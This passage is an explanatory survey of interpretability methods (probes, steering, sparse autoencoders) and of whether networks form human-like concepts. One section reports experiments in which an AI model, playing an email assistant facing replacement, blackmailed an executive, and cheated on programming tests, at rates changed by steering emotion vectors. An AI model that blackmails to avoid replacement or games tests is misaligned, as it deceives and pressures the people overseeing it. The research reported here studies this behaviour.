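If a layer has two units and the two groups' average activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is v = (2, 0), so on average only the first unit distinguishes the groups. To read the concept from a new activation vector h, the researcher projects h onto v by computing h · v / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

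Both methods depend on the choice of examples. If the sentences about dogs are also shorter than the rest, the difference in means will contain a component for length, and a trained probe may rely on length too.

The choice of labels also affected what probes found in Othello-GPT. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activation vectors whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with a hidden layer did well. This left open whether the model represented the board or the more powerful probes were computing it themselves. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked well. The model did have directions for the state of the board, but they represented whose disc was on a square rather than its colour.

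Even an accurate linear probe may detect information the model never uses. The activation vector at a token usually reflects the word the model has just processed, so a probe for "dog" can succeed by learning a list of words such as "terrier" and "leash". Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels or on an untrained network, and by testing it on a different type of text.

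In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuously represents what a character feels, even when the character's words don't show it. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues in which a speaker hid an emotion, the probe was right 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly contained little discernible emotion. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues.

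### Interventions

With h as the activation vector at a chosen layer and v̂ as the concept direction scaled to length 1, the two most common interventions are

adding the concept:  h′ = h + α · v̂

removing the concept:  h′ = h − (h · v̂) · v̂

The number α sets the strength of the change. If v̂ = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), adding the concept with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removing it gives (0, 4). Adding a direction this way is called steering. Researchers can also replace part of h with the corresponding part from a different input.

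Li and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT relies on its representation of the board. They altered the activation vectors until the probes classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that features for Texas became active partway through the computation. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step rather than recalling a memorised answer, because merely damaging the activation vector would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state.

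Interventions also have weaknesses. A strong enough push can produce activation vectors that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. A small push that has a large effect is better evidence, especially if a push in the opposite direction has the opposite effect. Negative results are also hard to interpret, since removing a direction may change nothing because the model also stores the same information elsewhere.

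### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods so far require the researcher to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activation vectors themselves. It has an encoder, which computes how active each feature in the dictionary is, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from those activations:

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

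The list z contains one number per feature, and the function f sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ_i z_i

so it penalises both errors in the reconstruction and heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance. In a common variant, TopK, the encoder keeps only the k largest activations, which makes the second penalty unnecessary. For Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

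The features come without names. To describe a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They then test the description by asking a language model to use it to pick out the words that activate the feature. The more accurately the model does this, the better the description fits.

The best-known feature, from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge.

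Two autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features, which is evidence against reading the dictionary as a list of the concepts the model actually uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

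Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so a feature can make sense to a reader and still depend on chance. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Older autoencoders that penalize activations were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the model's features.

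In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, from the reconstructed activation vectors worsened GPT-2's predictions only slightly, whereas removing a quarter as many stable features did far more damage. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to spelling. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

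Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space. For example, one run might find three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. None of the features would count as reappearing, because no cosine similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In such a case, the model may really use the region, even though the particular axes come from the autoencoder.

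Readable features may not even depend on training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network computes similar vectors each time it receives the same word, so one of its features can respond reliably to "dog". When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random input vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

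Heap and colleagues found a difference that did not show up in the standard scores. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In random networks, features responded to only one or a few words in every layer. So a feature that responds only to the word "dog" is weak evidence of a learned concept. A feature that responds to "terrier", "kennel" and "barking" but not to "wolf" is stronger evidence, because random weights are less likely to produce it.

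Korznikov and colleagues approached the same doubt from the other side, by keeping the language model intact and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the feature directions started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Their results for such restricted autoencoders were close to those for fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
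|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is slightly less damaging than it looks, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves 36% of a direction's squared length for training to determine. But the last row also matters for interventions, because a dictionary with largely random directions can be good enough to change what a model does. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has found the model's own units.

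In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the vectors. But three of them recovered 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Sparse autoencoders are therefore a good source of candidate concepts, but showing that a model has a particular concept requires separate tests.

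### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues ran many such tests on a single family of concepts. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion and each of 100 topics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories in which a character experiences the emotion, for a total of 205,200. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activation vectors within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e was

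v_e = μ_e − (1/171) · Σ_k μ_k

where μ_e is the average over all the stories about e. This is a difference in means, with the average of all the emotions as the comparison. It cancels whatever the stories have in common, and the topics largely cancel too because every emotion had the same 100. To remove other irrelevant variation, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there, and deleted them from the emotion vectors.

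Further tests applied the vectors to new situations, which are harder than stories written to order. In one set of prompts, users described events without naming an emotion. The "happy" vector activated when a user's daughter had taken her first steps, and the "afraid" vector when someone was breaking into a user's home. Another set changed only a number. A user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the overdose. The number has no emotional meaning alone, so the model must have combined it with the rest of the sentence. Later layers also distinguished "feeling" an emotion from "not feeling" it, whereas early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases.

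These emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or coming text, rather than one character's mood throughout a conversation. Their activations during the model's reply correlated at 0.87 with their activations at the last token before the reply, and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. The model also uses two nearly perpendicular sets of directions, one for the emotions of whoever is speaking and one for those of the other party. Neither set is specific to the AI assistant, and both also appear when two fictional people talk.

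Steering then showed that the vectors affect behaviour. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, like those used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's natural activation had predicted the model's preferences.

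These were large interventions, at half the typical length of an activation vector. Much smaller ones changed the model's behaviour in a test of blackmail. The model played an email assistant that learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, and at a steering strength of 5% the rates were:

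| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

General disruption of the model would not explain these opposite effects. A simple contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions would not explain them either, because adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a larger amount the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

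The results were similar for programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. Raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one of these runs, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "loving" made the model more likely to encourage a user's delusions, while subtracting it made the replies harsher.

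The emotion vectors therefore pass the tests of detection and use, which makes them learned concepts in the basic sense but is not evidence of feelings. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, states that none of the results show whether language models have subjective experiences. Representing emotions would help a model predict what people write whether or not it has such experiences, because an angry customer and a satisfied one write different messages.

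If the concepts come from predicting text, they should also exist in a model that was not trained as an assistant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on such a model, Gemma 2 27B, with a newly generated set of 205,200 stories. The main axis of variation among the 171 vectors again ran from unpleasant to pleasant and accounted for 26.7% of the variation, almost the same as in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original. A second axis, for emotional intensity, matched human ratings only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

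Much of this structure was already present in the vectors that Gemma assigns to tokens before any processing. The correlation in those vectors was 0.48 with pleasantness but only 0.18 with intensity. An orderly map of emotions is partly a product of word statistics, like the hierarchies of nouns in word2vec. It is therefore weaker evidence than the Tylenol test about whether a model grasps a situation. Hollowell did not repeat the steering experiments.

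The replication also revealed a problem with naming a vector after the word where it is most active. At least 52% of the emotion vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept by themselves. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the vector peaked there only 6.1% of the time. Part of the reason may be that language models gather the sentiment of a passage at neutral places such as punctuation marks, as earlier work had found.

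### Features shared between languages

A concept should not depend on the word for it, so translation is a natural test. A single representation that responds to "small", "petit" and "小" and affects the answer in each language is closer to a concept than three separate representations, which may be sets of word associations.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for shared parts in 20 open models, using Chinese, English, French, German, Swahili and Thai. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix and set its weights to zero to see how much the model's output vector changed. A neuron counted as related to a language if its removal mattered consistently across text in that language. It was "shared" if it was related to all six languages, and otherwise "exclusive". They then computed

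shared ratio = (number of shared neurons) / (average number of exclusive neurons per language)

The name "exclusive" is a little misleading, because a neuron that matters for five of the six languages still counts as exclusive. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of all neurons.

The ratio rose with each generation of similar models, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba released within a year. Within such series, its correlation with performance on multilingual tests averaged 0.92. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each series contains only a few models and anything else that improved between releases would also correlate with performance.

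Chen and colleagues removed the neurons and measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In older models such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, a shared neuron was about as important as an exclusive one. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones, in every language.

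Chen and colleagues interpret this as models developing abstract thought independent of any language. But a neuron that a model needs for every language might instead do a general job unrelated to meaning, such as keeping activation vectors at a suitable scale. Counting neurons can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show what a neuron represents.

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method replaces parts of a model with a cross-layer transcoder. This is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the layers compute instead of copying an activation vector. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others as the model produces an answer. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used the same core features for smallness and for opposites. These activated a feature for largeness,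 which the model translated into the language of the question.

To estimate how common this sharing is, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and measured what fraction of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more language-specific. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found highly similar features across languages, followed by language-specific steps that produce the words.

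The strongest evidence comes from swapping features. In English, French and Chinese prompts asking for the opposite of "small", the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Features identified using only English prompts therefore also worked in French and Chinese, which a separate list of associations for each language would not explain.

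The synonym swap required setting the new features to about six times their normal activation, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism. Even on short prompts, circuit tracing captures just a fraction of what the model computes, and understanding one result takes several hours of human work. The features shared between languages are also somewhat biased toward English. Those for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations, which makes English the model's default output language.

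## Do networks arrive at the concepts that people have?

A feature that works in English, French and Chinese may still be peculiar to one model. But some researchers think that networks with different designs and training data will form many of the same concepts, and that people already have most of them. If they are right, a network's concepts would depend more on the world it learns about than on its design, and it would be easier to give an AI goals in human terms.

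### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this view in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. An abstraction, in his sense, is a short summary of a system that keeps the information relevant far away from it and drops the rest. If X is the full state of the system, Y the state of something distant, and f(X) the summary, then

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

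so someone who knows only the summary can predict Y about as well as someone who knows every detail.

The hypothesis has three parts. *Abstractability* is the claim that most physical systems have a summary much smaller than the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of other learners will use roughly the same summaries. Any of these could be false while the others hold. For example, the world might have short summaries that people have never noticed.

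The case for abstractability comes from physics and from the practice of science. In a box of bouncing balls, a tiny uncertainty about one ball's position grows with every collision until nobody can predict the positions. The collisions don't change the number of balls, their total energy or the volume of the box, so these quantities still help to predict what happens later or elsewhere. A gear consists of a vast number of vibrating atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. Countless things could conceivably affect a sled's speed, even the phase of the moon, yet controlling about a dozen variables is enough to get the same speed every time. Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless it were common for a few variables to summarize a system in this way.

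He supports human-compatibility by pointing to how people learn words. They usually need only a few examples, which would be impossible if every conceivable set of physical states were a candidate meaning. The list of candidates must therefore be short, but this doesn't show why. People have similar brains, so shared innate preferences could explain it just as well as the structure of the world could. A network without those preferences might end up with a different list.

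An early computation tested abstractability in a large random network of variables that influence their neighbours. The information shared between two distant regions, each with 110 variables, had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. A reader pointed out in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that this is little evidence about human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

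Other readers doubted convergence. One saw rival scientific schools as evidence against the claim that each phenomenon has only one natural abstraction, which is stronger than the claim that useful abstractions exist. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this third island was an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes made it up. The two groups conceived of the same sea differently despite having similar brains.

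Wentworth replied that a mind need not use every natural abstraction. A tribe on an island near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims only that the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, so nobody has a concept of snow that differs very slightly from everyone else's. This version is more plausible but harder to test, since a network that lacks a human concept is no longer evidence against it. The research programme has also stayed small, with one to ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, which lists mostly theoretical results. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique, found fault with the programme's progress and methods. Most of the measurements come from people working on a similar idea.

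### Do separately trained networks agree?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicted that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and tasks. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should come to represent the same underlying reality.

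Two networks have different units, so comparing their activation vectors number by number would be meaningless. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. They gave a set of images to a vision network and the matching captions to a language model. For each image–caption pair i, they listed the k images closest to image i and the k captions closest to caption i, and counted the pairs on both lists:

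s_i = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3 and the nearest neighbours of a terrier's picture are pictures of a spaniel, a wolf and a fox. If the nearest neighbours of its caption are the captions for the spaniel, the wolf and a kennel, the terrier's score is 2/3 because two of the three neighbours match. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all pairs of pictures and captions.

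Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations, while weak networks differed in many ways. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models agreed more closely with vision networks. Huh and colleagues suggested three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

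They also proved that convergence would happen in an idealised world where every event produces exactly one image and one phrase. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur close together. In such a network, the similarity of the vectors for a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If lightning and thunder occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 10 ≈ 2.3. With one image and one phrase per event, these frequencies are the same in pictures and in text, so both networks learn the same similarities. Real data break the assumption. Huh and colleagues' own example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph can express.

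The agreement that Huh and colleagues measured was also modest. The score reached 0.16, so with k = 10 the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. By chance, the score would be about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was high or low.

Part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Some scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities at once, and the score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper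 networks are more likely to have a pair that scores high by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recomputed the score many times, and took the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

so a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the ability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Better models do agree more about which items are close to which, but there is little evidence that they increasingly arrange the whole set in the same way.

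How much two networks agree about an item's nearest neighbours depends on how many items there are to choose from. With 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle, and both networks pick it because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with DINOv2, a vision network that learns from images without labels. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two networks had in common fell from 0.135 (about one in seven) with 1,024 items to 0.008 (one in 125) with 15 million. This score held steady for pairs of networks of the same kind, and for image–text pairs when the neighbourhood always contained 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues concluded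 that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the members of each category differently.

They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks is weaker for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this difference to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and agreement with a vision network was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation. With good captions, agreement between images and text rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But Herbst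 and colleagues used 1,024 items at a time, so their result doesn't address the objection about finer distinctions.

Measurement noise also matters. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that correcting for how much each caption leaves out changes which models rank as most alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the nearest-neighbour test among the least demanding tests of agreement.

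A high score on a demanding test would still leave a philosophical problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls the disjunction problem. An internal state that responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Similarity scores cannot settle what the state represents, because two networks that share it would agree perfectly under either reading. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

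### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Comparisons with people matter more for human-compatibility. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a reverse dictionary, in which a language model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. The activation vector just before the answer represents the concept without depending on an ambiguous word like "bat". With 24 worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word 89% of the time.

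The model did more than look words up. When its only example paired the description with a false label, such as a random string, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. The pattern of similarities among its concepts also stabilized. After 24 examples, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the pattern after 120, whichever examples the researchers chose. Among 67 models, the more accurate ones had similar patterns, while the weaker ones differed from each other.

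Ningyu Xu and colleagues then used the vectors to predict human judgements, and compared them with FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector:

| Human judgement | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three pictured objects | 52% | 43% |
| Category of an object | 91% | 78% |

People agree with each other on the odd one out only about 68% of the time, and guessing gives 33%, so the language model's score is a little over halfway between chance and human agreement. Its errors were most common when people had chosen by colour or texture. The vectors also predicted ratings of features such as the speed or size of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature.

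Finally, the researchers compared the model with brain activity in three people who had looked at pictures of the objects in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity through changes in blood flow. They fitted a linear formula to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's vector for the object. The formula predicted activity in many visual areas, particularly those that respond to categories such as faces and places. In the early areas, which process simpler visual detail, vectors derived from human similarity judgements explained more of the activity than the model's vectors did. Such predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Gröger and colleagues note that fits with many dimensions can inflate apparent agreement, and the formula, like a probe, may rely on information that the model hardly uses.

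These results all come from a task designed to bring concepts out. Ningyu Xu and colleagues caution that language models don't necessarily use the same representations when they write ordinary text.

### What text leaves out

The weakness on colour and texture is part of a wider pattern. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words using the instructions human raters had received. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct link to the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, and five actions with different parts of the body. For "flower", a rater would judge how much people experience it by smelling and how much through actions of the torso.

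The researchers then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, compared with 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. This pattern remained after they controlled for concreteness, so an excess of concrete words does not explain it.

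GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on scales more closely related to vision. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. Training on images is a natural explanation, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in ways that their developers have not fully disclosed.

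### Rating words and describing them freely

A model can predict how people would rate a word but still list different associations for it than people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on both rating words and listing associations. In the listing task, which was open-ended, each model gave four properties or situations it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. A person asked about "art" might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations, then calculated how the share of each type varied from word to word.

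The estimated correlation between two separate groups of people on these shares is 0.97. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.26 and 0.30. The models produced more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. Larger models did no better, and a second experiment with different words gave nearly the same result. The human figure is an average over many people, so a single person would also fall short of it, but that would not explain why models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

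When the models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words used in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when describing freely.

This resembles the difference between detecting a concept and using it. In two Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features that correlated with many of the human ratings, mostly at 0.6 to 0.8. Raising the feature for social content in one of the models increased the share of social properties in its answers by about 15 percentage points. So the models contain the information and it can affect their output, but they don't ordinarily use it where people would. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may be part of the cause, because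 models without it were moderately closer to people.

### Vision networks, monkeys and children

Researchers can compare vision networks with animals and young children, who cannot fill in a rating scale. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares over 200 networks with macaques, US children and adults, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In each of three tasks, the participant or network chose the image that matched a sample. The match could depend on what the images showed, how regular a shape was, or a relation between parts.

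As tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices departed further from those of human adults. Yet the networks' internal similarities partly matched those of all the human groups. Design, size and training with language all affected how human-like a network was. This fits poorly with a strong version of convergence, in which these factors should matter less and less, but these networks may not be capable enough for convergence to show.

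### Do networks copy human categories or find them?

Agreement between a language model and people is weak evidence for convergence, because people wrote the text the model learns from. A model that predicts human writing has to represent the distinctions people make, whether or not those distinctions are natural. Agreement among language models is weak evidence too, since they learn from overlapping collections of text. The results of Qihui Xu and colleagues look like copying from human text, because the models did best on features such as pleasantness and worst on bodily movement, which people may seldom describe.

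Networks that have never read any text should be more informative. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether an image belonged to a category, and let each network develop its own list of 20 numbers to represent each category. Averaged over 30 networks, the similarities among these lists correlated at 0.14 and 0.29 with two models of human concepts. The correlations for individual networks averaged below 0.1.

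The networks agreed somewhat better with each other, at 0.35, and one could pass a concept to another. In one experiment, the first network learned 100 categories and the second learned all of them except one, such as "apple". The researchers then trained a translator between the two sets of lists. Using the first network's list for "apple", the second network could recognise apples with 73% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But people had chosen the categories and labelled the images, so this experiment doesn't rule out copying either.

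DINOv2 was trained without labels or captions, yet it agrees with language models on broad categories. This is the best evidence here that some human concepts reflect structure outside language, although people still chose what to photograph. Colour is a similar case. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are, once from how often they occur together in images and once from text. Both estimates roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive.

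With a concept such as justice, it is hard to tell whether a network is copying people or finding structure in the world. One of Wentworth's readers expected justice to be less natural than "tree", because it probably depends on human instincts and history. The reader also observed that a concept becomes useful for predicting distant events once enough influential people act on it. Courts and protests are part of the world, and a network that has to predict what people write about them needs some concept of justice. A network trained only on images of galaxies would not need one.

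## Can networks combine their concepts systematically?

A network could form every concept people have and still combine them poorly. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argued that the ability to combine concepts is basic to thought and that connectionism cannot explain it. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone has answered this argument.

### The 1988 argument

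Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with the connectionists that minds contain representations, but disagreed with them about whether the representation of a complex thought has parts. In a classical system, their term for one that works on symbols, the representation of "A and B" contains the representation of A, so a rule that applies to anything of the form "X and Y" can extract A. In a connectionist network, one node might stand for "A and B" and another for A, but the first node has no parts for a rule to work on. If it tends to switch on the second, that is usually because the two were active together during training.

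Fodor and Pylyshyn began with an old argument that mental representations have parts. People can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and a finite mind can do this only by building them from a finite stock of parts. Rumelhart and McClelland had doubted that people have this ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed such failures on limited memory and pointed out that people have no trouble with "the house that Jack built". They then turned to systematicity so their case would not depend on this ability. Systematicity is easier to accept because it concerns only ordinary sentences.

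Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with sentences about introductions. It runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Nobody has ever met a person who understood only one of them.
2. Since this holds for everyone, it is a fact about how minds work and needs an explanation.
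3. A classical system provides one. It represents the thought as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation of introducing. To build this expression it needs the relation, the three names and a way to put them together, and with these it can also build I(b, c, a).
4. A connectionist network provides none. The pattern of activity for the first sentence need not contain patterns for Ann, Bill and Claire, so the network could represent that sentence and have nothing for the other. Training might give it both, but its design does not require this.
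5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts.

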